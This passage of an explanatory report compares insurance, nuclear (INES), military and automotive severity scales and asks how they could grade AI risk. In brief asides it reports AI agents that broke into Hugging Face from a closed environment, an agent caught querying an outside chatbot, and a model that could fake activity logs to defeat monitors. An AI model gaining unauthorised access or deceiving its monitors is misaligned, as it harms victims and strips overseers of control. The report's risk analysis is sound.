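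Insurance customers might prefer one occurrence or many, depending on their policies. For example, a wholesaler's AI agent might get 1,000 orders wrong, at a loss of $50,000 each. The wholesaler's policy has a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $10 million, both per occurrence. If each order is a separate occurrence, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If the 1,000 orders are one occurrence, the total is $50 million and the insurer pays $10 million. Silverstein wanted two occurrences because the limit capped his payout, but this wholesaler would want one because of the deductible.

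Policy writers could group losses by cause, as one of the World Trade Center forms did, but the cause might be a particular model version, a flaw in its training that also affects later versions, or the developer's general carelessness. Grouping by model version within a fixed period would be simpler and wouldn't require anyone to define a capability, but it would count losses from a flaw shared by several versions as separate events.

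### Pricing AI disasters that haven't happened

An insurer with records of past losses can set a price without a detailed theory of how losses happen, but no such records exist for catastrophic AI losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government apply to AI a method it uses for terrorism.

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the 11 September attacks. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run an annual "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate their losses. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond.

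In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malicious software disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Insurers calculate their losses, including how much would fall below their deductibles and how much the government would have to cover. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so Carpenter and colleagues think an AI version would be cheap to try.

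They expect it to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, because underwriters have to attach costs to each scenario. They also think planners might use the scenarios to find where a backup or an emergency switch is missing. But they concede that AI disasters could be global and could set off further disasters, while the terrorism scenarios are narrow. The loss estimates would also be hard to check, since seven hundred insurers can all make the same mistake about an event nobody has seen.

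### Whether the scenarios need capabilities

For the data call, insurers estimate how much a given event would cost, not how likely it is. An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), reproduces another of the Treasury's scenarios, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, 15,000 curies of caesium, 100 pounds of TNT, and the wind's direction and speed. It omits how the terrorists got the caesium or learned to build the bomb, because insurers don't need that to estimate the cost of an empty business district.

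An AI scenario could work the same way. The government might ask insurers to assume that an AI agent destroys the records of a payroll company with 20,000 business customers, and that each customer loses $30,000 a day for five days. The loss is 20,000 × $30,000 × 5, or $3 billion. The figure would be the same if a human hacker or a burst pipe destroyed the records. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit similarly defend their plan by arguing that the damage from AI disasters will involve kinds of events that insurers already consider in other settings.

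This is convincing for power cuts and disabled computers, but less so for harms nobody has thought of, because listing known kinds of damage won't reveal an unknown kind. Such harms are the main worry in *Dark Speculation*, which sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet, and argues that insurers can't put a probability on the last group. The paper proposes that one team keep inventing detailed scenarios while independent underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost.

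Likelihood is where capabilities become hard to avoid. The simplest insurance model in the paper adds up the losses from a random number of events:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>

Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *N*(*t*) is the number of events by then, and each *Z* is the loss from one event. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. If the payroll disaster happens once in 1,000 years on average, the expected loss is $3 million a year, and if it happens once in 50 years, it is $60 million. The severity is $3 billion in both cases, but the fair price of insuring against it is twenty times higher in the second.

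An underwriter choosing between those frequencies before any such disaster has happened would want to know whether current agents can get into a payroll system, how often they take destructive actions, and how many have the necessary access. The first question is about capability, the second about behaviour, and the third about affordances. The underwriter could ask experts for a single probability without mentioning any specific ability, but the experts would surely consider abilities when answering.

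Capability can also affect the size of the loss. The Treasury's 168 hours is an assumption given to the insurers. A more capable agent might also corrupt the backups and extend the five days to ten, doubling the payroll loss to $6 billion. A scenario can specify ten days without requiring insurers to assess the agent, but whoever writes it needs some reason to think ten days is plausible. The simple formula also treats the size of each loss as independent of the number of events, which is doubtful if better models make disasters both more common and more costly.

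Trout (2024) proposed a government insurance scheme for AI disasters that would be compulsory for developers whose models are trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which SB 53 also uses as a stand-in for capability. A scheme could instead cover every AI developer and charge small ones very little, but it would then have to assess thousands of companies that pose almost no catastrophic risk.

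Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high yield but lose their value if a predefined disaster occurs, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains. The definition of the disaster could be purely financial. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests using the Cyber Monitoring Centre's experts to decide whether a cyber event has met agreed criteria. A bond might pay out whenever they rated an AI-related event as Category 5, which they could do without testing the model. Investors would still have to estimate how likely such a rating was before deciding what yield to demand.

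## Nuclear power: an event scale that mixes harm with failed safeguards

Nuclear regulators grade disasters and failed safeguards on the same scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). They grade the failure of a reactor's backup pump, for example, even when no accident follows and an insurer has nothing to pay.

The scale was a response to the nuclear accidents of the 1980s, above all the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency first convened experts in 1989 to design it, according to *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a page by Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA. The two agencies introduced it in 1990, drawing on French and Japanese scales. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below,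 according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

### Seven levels and three criteria

Assessors rate an event on three criteria and use the highest rating. The first is the effect on people and the environment. The second is damage to barriers and controls at the site, such as a melted reactor core. The third is defence in depth, meaning the layers of equipment and procedure that should stop a single fault from becoming an accident.

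| Level | Name | What can put an event there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Release above several tens of thousands of terabecquerels | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Release of thousands to tens of thousands | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Release of hundreds to thousands, several radiation deaths, or severe core damage | Three Mile Island, US, 1979 |
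| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Release of tens to hundreds, one radiation death, or melted fuel | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Radiation burns, or a near accident with no safeguards left | Davis-Besse, US, 2002 |
| 2 | Incident | A worker's dose above the legal annual limit, or significant failures of safeguards | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Minor problems with safeguards | Monju, Japan, 1995 |

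A terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays per second. Because some substances do more harm than others, assessors convert every release into the equivalent amount of iodine-131. One terabecquerel of caesium-137, which stays in the soil for decades, counts as 40 terabecquerels of iodine-131.

The top levels therefore depend mainly on how much radioactive material escaped, and only partly on how much it harmed people. The IAEA chose this because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a terrible accident, and a rating based on doses alone would make the accident look minor. In seismologists' terms, Levels 6 and 7 are closer to a measure of magnitude than of intensity.

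Reactor technology also affects ratings even at the upper levels of the scale. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 because of the damage to the reactor core. The accident released too little iodine to reach Level 4 on that basis alone. The IAEA counts a melted core among "actual consequences", although most people who ask how bad a nuclear accident was are not thinking of the owner's loss of a reactor.

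The level names have shifted from describing risk towards describing harm. In the IAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) User’s Manual* (2001), Level 5 was an "accident with off-site risk" and Level 4 an accident without significant off-site risk, whereas the current names refer to consequences.

### Grading an accident that didn't happen

An event rated only on defence in depth can't go above Level 3. For shut-down reactors and facilities such as fuel plants, assessors start with the worst accident the facility could have had, then count the independent safety layers that were still working. If the worst case is Level 5 or above, an event that leaves three layers is Level 1, one that leaves two is Level 2, and one that leaves one or none is Level 3. If the worst case is only Level 3 or 4, each of these ratings is one level lower.

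Events at running reactors are rated under separate rules. Assessors consider how often the initial fault is expected to occur and how much of the safety equipment was available to deal with it. They can raise the rating by one level if several safeguards failed for the same reason, or if the event revealed bad procedures or a poor safety culture.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the cooling water. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, so a scale based on deaths or financial losses would have captured little more than the cost of repairs. To rate the event at Level 3, engineers had to know what the lining could withstand and whether the emergency pumps would have been adequate if it had burst.

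If we removed the rules about safeguards, Level 1 would disappear, because it covers only weakened defence in depth. Levels 2 and 3 would keep only their cases of contamination and overexposure. The scale would still rank Chernobyl above Tokaimura, but regulators could not use it to rank Davis-Besse above a stuck valve.

INES covers only radiation safety in civilian use, so it excludes an electrician's fatal shock at a nuclear plant but may include a harmless fault in a cooling system. The IAEA also excludes sabotage and other malicious acts from the scale. An AI scale with the same exclusion would omit most of the cyberattacks and weapons plots that worry AI companies.

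### Fukushima's climb to Level 7

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan revised its rating of the accident three times. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's page *The International Nuclear Event Scale* describes how regulators can issue a provisional rating while details are missing and explain any later change.

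Japan's nuclear regulator first rated the Fukushima accident at Level 3, for the loss of cooling. It raised the rating to Level 4 on 12 March, after instruments picked up signs of damaged fuel, and to Level 5 for each of the three reactors on 18 March. On 12 April it rated the accident as a whole at Level 7, because it now had estimates of the release. The basis for the ratings thus shifted from failed safeguards to damaged barriers, and then to the radioactive material released. France's nuclear regulator was already publicly calling the accident a Level 6 by 15 March.

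Japan's nuclear regulator estimated Fukushima's release at 370,000 terabecquerels, counting 130,000 of iodine plus 40 times the 6,100 of caesium. A separate government commission estimated 630,000. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million. Fukushima's release was between 7% and 12% of Chernobyl's, yet the two accidents have the same rating.

The scale stops at Level 7, so it could not show how much larger Chernobyl's release was than Fukushima's. If Level 7 begins at 50,000 terabecquerels and each higher level began at ten times the one below, Level 8 would begin at 500,000 and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would then be a 9, and Fukushima would be a 7 on the regulator's estimate or an 8 on the commission's.

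Japan also changed its definition of the event in April, when it merged three Level 5 accidents into one. The merger probably made no difference to the level, since a third of 370,000 terabecquerels is still well above the threshold for Level 7. But it meant that the world has had two Level 7 accidents instead of four.

INES counts only deaths from radiation, so its rating leaves out one of the largest harms at Fukushima. Officials in the prefecture attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, including the strain of evacuation on elderly and sick people. Some of those who died had fled the tsunami's damage rather than the radiation, so it is uncertain how many of the deaths were due to the nuclear accident.

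### Two replacements, in becquerels and in dollars

David Smythe, a geophysicist at the University of Glasgow, proposed an alternative in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale* (2011). Smythe objected that INES stops at 7, that its levels are too coarse for comparing accidents, and that it was built for public relations more than for science. The most serious complaint was that INES confuses magnitude with intensity. Smythe would measure only magnitude:

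*M* = log₁₀(20 × *R*)

Here *R* is the release into the air outside the site, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 keeps the results close to the familiar INES numbers. The figures above give Chernobyl a magnitude of 8.0 and Fukushima 6.9 or 7.1. When Japan's regulator raised its estimate to 770,000 terabecquerels that June, Fukushima's magnitude would have risen to 7.2. Doubling the estimate adds only 0.3, so early errors matter less than on a scale where a revised estimate can move an accident up a whole level.

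Smythe's formula has no upper limit and requires no knowledge of reactor design. But it cannot rate Davis-Besse, since an event with no release has no magnitude. It doesn't measure harm either. The wind carried most of Fukushima's release over the Pacific, but the same quantity blown towards Tokyo would have had the same magnitude. The formula also excludes releases into water, so it omits Fukushima's releases into the sea.

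Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette measured accidents by cost instead. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), they collected 175 nuclear accidents and incidents and compared the INES ratings, Smythe's magnitudes and the losses in dollars. The losses include property damage, clean-up, lost electricity and deaths, with each death valued at $6 million. Many of the events had no published INES rating, and the published ratings often didn't match the losses. They calculated that Fukushima would have needed a rating between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

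| Accident | INES level | Cost in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | $259 billion |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | $166 billion |
| Monju, 1995 | 1 | $15.5 billion |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | $11 billion |

Giving Fukushima the same rating as Chernobyl looks much more reasonable when the accidents are compared by cost. Chernobyl released 8 to 14 times as much radioactive material as Fukushima but cost only about one and a half times as much. Fukushima was expensive because land and buildings cost a lot in Japan, and the country evacuated and cleaned up a large area.

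Monju shows how ranking nuclear accidents by financial loss can mislead. Liquid sodium leaked from the prototype reactor's cooling system and caught fire. No radiation escaped, but the plant stayed shut for more than 14 years. Japanese taxpayers bore a real loss of $15.5 billion, but that doesn't mean the public was in more danger than at Three Mile Island. A safety regulator who ranked accidents by cost would rate the stranded investment at Monju as worse than a meltdown.

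Comparing accidents by cost does, however, show clearly how unequal they are. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined, a difference that is almost invisible on a seven-level scale.

### The IAEA's defence

The IAEA had answered part of this criticism before Fukushima. It describes INES as a way to tell the public promptly how significant an event is, and advises against using it to compare the safety of plants or countries. Countries report minor events differently, and events at Level 2 or above are so rare that a country's total can change a lot from year to year by chance.

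Ranking countries by their number of events would penalize honest reporting, which is a good reason not to publish league tables. A country that reports every faulty valve will have more Level 1 events than one that hides them. AI companies would have the same incentive to hide near misses if a regulator ranked them by how many they reported.

The defence is weaker for the top of the scale, because Level 7 did not communicate severity clearly. People who heard in April 2011 that Fukushima now had the same rating as Chernobyl could easily have concluded that the releases were similar. The IAEA also encourages comparison by describing each level as about ten times more severe than the one below. It could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing the estimated release next to the level, as the Cyber Monitoring Centre does with estimated financial losses from cyber events.

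### Grading the hazard before any accident

INES rates events, but the US Department of Energy also has to decide how carefully to treat its nuclear facilities when nothing has gone wrong. It classifies them mostly by how much radioactive material they contain. Category 1 facilities, mainly large reactors, could cause significant harm beyond the site. Category 2 facilities could cause such harm elsewhere on the site, and Category 3 facilities only in the immediate area.

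The department derives its threshold quantities from a model of harm. The 1992 standard set the Category 3 threshold at the amount of material that could give someone 30 metres away a radiation dose of 10 rem, and the Category 2 threshold at the amount that could give someone 100 metres away a dose of 1 rem. The average American receives about 0.6 rem in a year. For a mixture, the assessor divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds the results. A building with 60% of the threshold for one substance and 50% for another has a total of 1.1, which is above 1, so it belongs in the higher category.

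For plutonium-239, the Category 3 threshold was 8.4 grams. The department later raised it to 38.6 grams, largely because of newer estimates of how much harm a given intake does. The dose that the department was trying to prevent stayed the same. GovAI recommends deriving AI thresholds from harm in this way, but Anterola and colleagues couldn't complete such a derivation for biological weapons.

American laboratories that handle microbes use biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4 and set precautions such as sealed cabinets, filtered air and full-body suits. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish them. The level depends on both the microbe and the work. Routine tests on samples from Covid patients need Level 2, while growing the virus in culture needs Level 3. The level also depends on whether a vaccine or treatment exists, so it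 can fall even if the microbe hasn't changed.

Biosafety levels don't rank microbes by how many people they kill. Laboratories usually handle seasonal flu at Level 2 and Ebola at Level 4, but the World Health Organization estimates that seasonal flu kills 290,000 to 650,000 people a year, while the largest Ebola epidemic, from 2014 to 2016, killed about 11,300. The levels make sense for protecting laboratory technicians, because Ebola is far more likely than flu to kill an infected technician, and that infection could start an outbreak.

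### A common hazard scale for AI

On 17 November 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an AI scale modelled on both systems. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) as his plan. Kelly argues that nuclear facilities have hazard categories with required safeguards, while AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

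Under the plan, the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would have full access to models and facilities, and would check whether the safeguards matched each model's level.

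A shared scale would prevent mismatches like the one in April 2026, when OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic didn't. Kelly also expects common standards to help courts decide who is liable. But the plan leaves the agencies to choose what the levels measure, and six months is a short time for a question the companies have worked on for three years.

### What would stand in for the plutonium

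Radioactive inventory works well as a measure of hazard. Inspectors can weigh it before an accident and add up the quantities of different substances after converting them to a common unit. It also sets an upper limit on the release, since a fire can't release more plutonium than the building contains.

Training computation is the easiest thing to measure about an AI model, but nobody has a way to convert computing operations into deaths, as rem per gram converts an amount of radioactive material into a dose. Capability tests are more closely connected to harm. METR's comparison of twelve company policies shows that companies already tie protection of model weights and limits on deployment to capability thresholds, much as biosafety levels tie suits and filters to microbes. But a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas an inspector who weighs 30 grams of plutonium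 can rule out 300.

Affordances come closer to an inventory. An agent that can move money only from an account holding $40 million can lose at most $40 million from it. A regulator could set thresholds of $100 million in accessible funds and 10,000 patients whose treatment the agent can alter, then add the agent's fractions of each threshold, as the Energy Department does. An agent with access to $60 million and 5,000 patients would score 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and move up a category. The regulator would not have to test the agent's capabilities, but would have to treat control over one patient's treatment as equivalent to control over $10,000.

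Classifying agents by an inventory of their access would suit a hospital or a bank that wants to know how carefully to supervise an agent. It works only if the agent's access stays within the inventory, and an agent, unlike plutonium, can acquire more of what the inventory counts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face began in a closed environment with no internet access, so an inspector who listed what they could access at the start would have put them in the lowest category. An inventory of access also misses the danger from a chatbot that controls nothing but explains to somebody how to culture a pathogen.

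Kelly wants the scale to cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. With weapons, a person causes the harm after reading the model's answer. In cyberattacks and loss of control, a model may gain access that nobody gave it. The agencies would therefore probably have to define at least the higher levels by capability, perhaps combined with access, much as biosafety levels depend on both the microbe and the work being done with it. The same model might need light precautions for summarising documents offline and much heavier ones for running commands on a networked computer.

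The INES approach could be used to grade the near misses that such a scale would have to cover. An assessor would estimate the worst accident the agent could have caused and count the independent safeguards still working when somebody stopped it. OpenAI's own monitoring caught the agent that queried an outside chatbot in September, but the victim had to stop the July break-in, so the July event would rate as more severe if judged only by the remaining safeguards. The count is reliable only if the safeguards really are independent, and a model able to fake its activity logs might defeat several monitors at once if they all rely on those logs.

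## Weapons and cars: what software and automation did to injury scales

MIL-STD-882, the US military's safety standard for weapons and other equipment, already rates software by what it controls, which is close to taking an inventory of an AI agent's access. ISO 26262, the standard carmakers use, rates a hazard lower if a driver could avoid the crash. Both standards grade harm mainly by injury, and both have had to cover machines that act without a person.

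### Four categories and a money limit that moved

The current version, E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which replaced version D, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000). An accident belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms listed for it, which also include environmental damage.

| Category | Injury or illness | Loss in version D | Loss in version E |
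|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | death or permanent total disability | over $1 million | $10 million or more |
| Critical | permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $200,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | at least one lost working day | $10,000 to $200,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | no lost working days | $2,000 to $10,000 | under $100,000 |

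The injury wording hardly changed between the two versions, but the dollar limits between categories rose five- or tenfold. Inflation explains little of this, since US consumer prices had risen by only about a third. A crash that destroyed a $5 million drone and hurt nobody would have been Catastrophic in 2011 and Critical in 2013. Version D had told managers to set the dollar limits for each system according to its size, so some programs may already have been using higher figures.

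Both versions class a death as Catastrophic. Losses just above $1 million used to fall in the same category, but the smallest loss in it is now $10 million. Money limits go out of date in a way that deaths don't, and revising them changes how large a loss the scale ranks alongside a death.

One death is enough for the top category, so a fall that kills one mechanic and an explosion that kills 300 sailors are both rated Catastrophic.

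### Adding probability

Engineers combine the severity category with the probability of the accident, using a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

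Suppose an aircraft's fuel pump has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a fatal fire during its life. Under version D's suggested figures, that probability is Remote, so the risk is Serious. A better seal might cut the chance to one in two million, which is Improbable, and the risk would fall to Medium. It can't fall to Low, because the matrix has no Low cell for a possible death. To get below Medium, the team would have to eliminate the hazard, and training or protective clothing doesn't count as eliminating it.

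The risk level determines who has to accept the risk. In version D's example, a program manager could accept a Medium risk, but a High risk required a much more senior acquisition official.

### Why software has no failure probability

A factory can estimate the failure rate of a fuel pump by running 1,000 of them until some break. This method doesn't work for software, because every copy of a program has the same flaws and fails in the same circumstances. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, so for software it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has.

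| Control category | What the software does | Checks required if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | the same |
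| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | analysis of requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | informs an operator's decisions, but the operator needn't act to avoid an accident | analysis of requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | none |

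The first four categories also require in-depth safety testing if a death is possible.

A hoist that lifts ammunition through a ship could crush a sailor. In the advisory version, a program suggests when to run the hoist, and a sailor looks down the shaft before pressing the button. The software is Influential because the hoist stays still if the sailor does nothing. In the autonomous version, the program starts the hoist itself, and nobody can stop it in time.

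The possible injury is Catastrophic in both the autonomous and advisory versions of the program, but engineers must examine the detailed design and code only for the autonomous one. If they skip the required checks, they must record the software's contribution to risk as High for the autonomous version and Medium for the advisory one.

The control categories measure the software's authority over hardware and the chance for somebody to intervene, which makes them closer to affordances than to capabilities. The autonomous hoist would get closer inspection than the advisory one even if it ran on a dozen lines of code and the advisory one ran on a frontier model. Without these categories, the rule would depend on severity alone.

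The weak point is the assumption that the sailor keeps looking down the shaft. If the program has been right 5,000 times, the sailor may press the button at every prompt without looking, and the advisory software then controls the hoist in practice. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) similarly warns in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* that semi-autonomous software may be no safer than fully autonomous software, because pilots who share control with automation have sometimes lost track of which mode it was in.

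The categories have stayed the same since 2012, through one revision. Change 1, from September 2023, added a definition of civilian harm that includes effects on essential services. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, and the severity table isn't among them. A weapon that cut off a town's water would therefore still need to cause one of the kinds of harm already in the table to get a severity category.

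DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical group found 62 gaps in the standard, but that there will be a version F only if the department approves a revision. A Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May still cites version E.

### How carmakers rate a hazard

MIL-STD-882E gives little detail about which safeguards suit which level of risk, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025). The paper proposes filling the gap with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability.

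Severity runs from S0 to S3. One way to choose the class is to use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), on which doctors grade single injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (generally not survivable). *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, gives the thresholds below.

| Class | Injuries | AIS threshold |
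|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | less than a 10% chance of any AIS injury |
| S1 | light and moderate | more than a 10% chance of AIS 1 or above |
| S2 | severe, survival probable | more than a 10% chance of AIS 3 or above |
| S3 | survival uncertain, or fatal | more than a 10% chance of AIS 5 or 6 |

These classes refer only to injuries to people, so they need no revision when cars gain new abilities. But they include a probability, so they aren't a pure measure of severity. They also don't depend on the number of victims, so a crash that kills one driver and a coach crash that kills 40 passengers are both S3.

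Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a highway. Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is how well the driver, passengers or people nearby could avoid the harm by reacting in time. C3 means the situation is difficult or impossible to control.

A table then converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Hazards below A get the label QM, for "quality management", and need only a company's ordinary quality procedures.

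For classes of 1 and above, the table gives the same result as adding the three numbers: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. A possibly fatal crash that drivers can normally avoid (S3, E4, C2) gets the same rating as a survivable one that they can hardly avoid (S2, E4, C3). This is arithmetic on ranks, which Stevens warned about, and it assumes that a step in severity counts as much as a step in controllability.

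### Taking the driver away

Engineers number driving automation from 1 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the car monitors the road and may alert the driver to take over. A Level 4 car can operate without a driver in some conditions, and a Level 5 car can do so in all conditions.

Becker and colleagues considered what happens if a lane-keeping system suddenly stops working. On a fast highway the car could leave the road and kill someone, so the worst case is S3 and E4. Their overall ratings imply the following controllability classes for that case.

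| Who can take over | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| A distracted driver, or nobody | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

The possible injury is the same in both rows. The car may be the same too, since an attentive driver and a distracted one could be using identical Level 2 systems. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers need around ten seconds to refocus on the road. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in ten seconds.

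For some hazards, removing the driver doesn't change the rating. If the system steers too hard, the rating is D at every level of automation, presumably because even an attentive driver may not be able to correct a violent swerve.

Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for automated vehicles, so they assumed a rating of C3 for Levels 4 and 5 because some designs at those levels have no steering wheel or pedals. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards, since the person in the driver's seat may be blind or may never have learned to drive.

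The C3 assumption is cautious, but it makes the rating depend only on severity and exposure, not on controllability. A slow drift that a backup computer could easily correct may get the same rating as a sudden swerve into oncoming traffic.

### What replaced the driver

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A self-driving car can also kill someone when nothing is broken, for example because its camera can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these shortcomings. They are dangerous because the car lacks a capability, whereas AI companies' frameworks mostly concern models that are too capable. The pedestrian's injuries are graded the same way whichever standard applies.

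According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), engineers who follow ISO 21448 borrow the severity, exposure and controllability classes from ISO 26262 and set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum crash rate for each severity class. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) similarly sets a minimum average time between occurrences for each type of pedestrian collision.

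Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company allows one fatal collision per 100 million hours of driving, and a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 100 hours. The limit for each encounter is then 100 divided by 100 million, or a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal collision. The calculation no longer includes controllability, so the limit is the same whether a driver, a backup computer or a slower route prevents the collision. The limit is also the kind of complete risk tolerance that Stelling and colleagues found missing from AI companies' policies.

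Exposure also needed rethinking. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) discusses an earlier risk model that took its exposure figures from experienced people driving a set route, and objects that exposure depends on the automated system. A self-driving car that keeps a longer distance from other vehicles, or avoids difficult junctions, will meet different dangers than a human driver would.

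Other engineers kept controllability but applied it to the car instead of the driver. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) defines it as the capability of the car's own risk-reducing manoeuvre to avoid a hazard or limit the consequences. On this definition, a car that can steer around an obstacle might get a better rating than one that can only brake. Assessors now have to measure what the car can do, whereas previously they mainly had to judge how people would react.

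That paper also rewrites the severity classes, adding property damage and putting serious injuries in the top class with deaths. Other work keeps the original classes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts with numerical rates and probabilities, then converts them into the original classes to determine the ASIL. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, still uses S, E and C. Its simple rule-based baseline estimates controllability partly from whether the car has a driver.

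The military and car standards therefore changed in much the same way. Engineers could keep grading injuries as before because human bodies hadn't changed, but they had to replace or reinterpret the factors used alongside the injury classes. Those factors were based on the assumption either that parts fail at random or that a person could take over.

### Whether this concerns severity at all

One could object that all of this concerns risk rather than severity. A fatal crash is S3 with or without a driver, and only the chance of avoiding it has changed. Becker and colleagues likewise explain that a low ASIL doesn't make a hazard less severe. The objection is right as a matter of definition, and it supports the idea that a severity scale can be defined without reference to capabilities.

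The separation isn't perfect. Injuries depend heavily on impact speed, and braking before a collision may make an otherwise fatal crash survivable. An engineer who predicts the severity class therefore has to assume something about the braking.

The more practical reply is that engineers choose safeguards by the combined rating. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car to keep its distance from the one ahead. On a tightly curved exit ramp, the radar may not work well enough and the car could hit the vehicle in front. The severity is S3 and the exposure E2. If the driver can easily take over, controllability is C0 or C1 and the combined rating is QM, so ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures in that situation, even though the crash could kill. The final rating uses the worst situation and might be higher. The QM rating depends on the judgement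 that drivers can easily take over, and Van Eikema Hommes questions the evidence for that.

Engineers can avoid the problem by using severity alone. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on aircraft software, sets the level of scrutiny by how bad the effects of a software error would be. Van Eikema Hommes considers this the most conservative approach and suggests it when there is no valid data on probability. DO-178C shows that safeguards can be based on harm without any estimate of capability or control.

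Such a rule would subject both programs for the ammunition hoist to the strictest checks, which would mean some extra work on the advisory one. It would add much more work for general-purpose AI, because nearly every chatbot would end up in the top class, as it would under the EU's option of classifying models by their most dangerous use. A regulator with time to inspect only ten models would need a criterion other than severity to choose them.

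## Software vulnerability scores and their extension to AI safeguards

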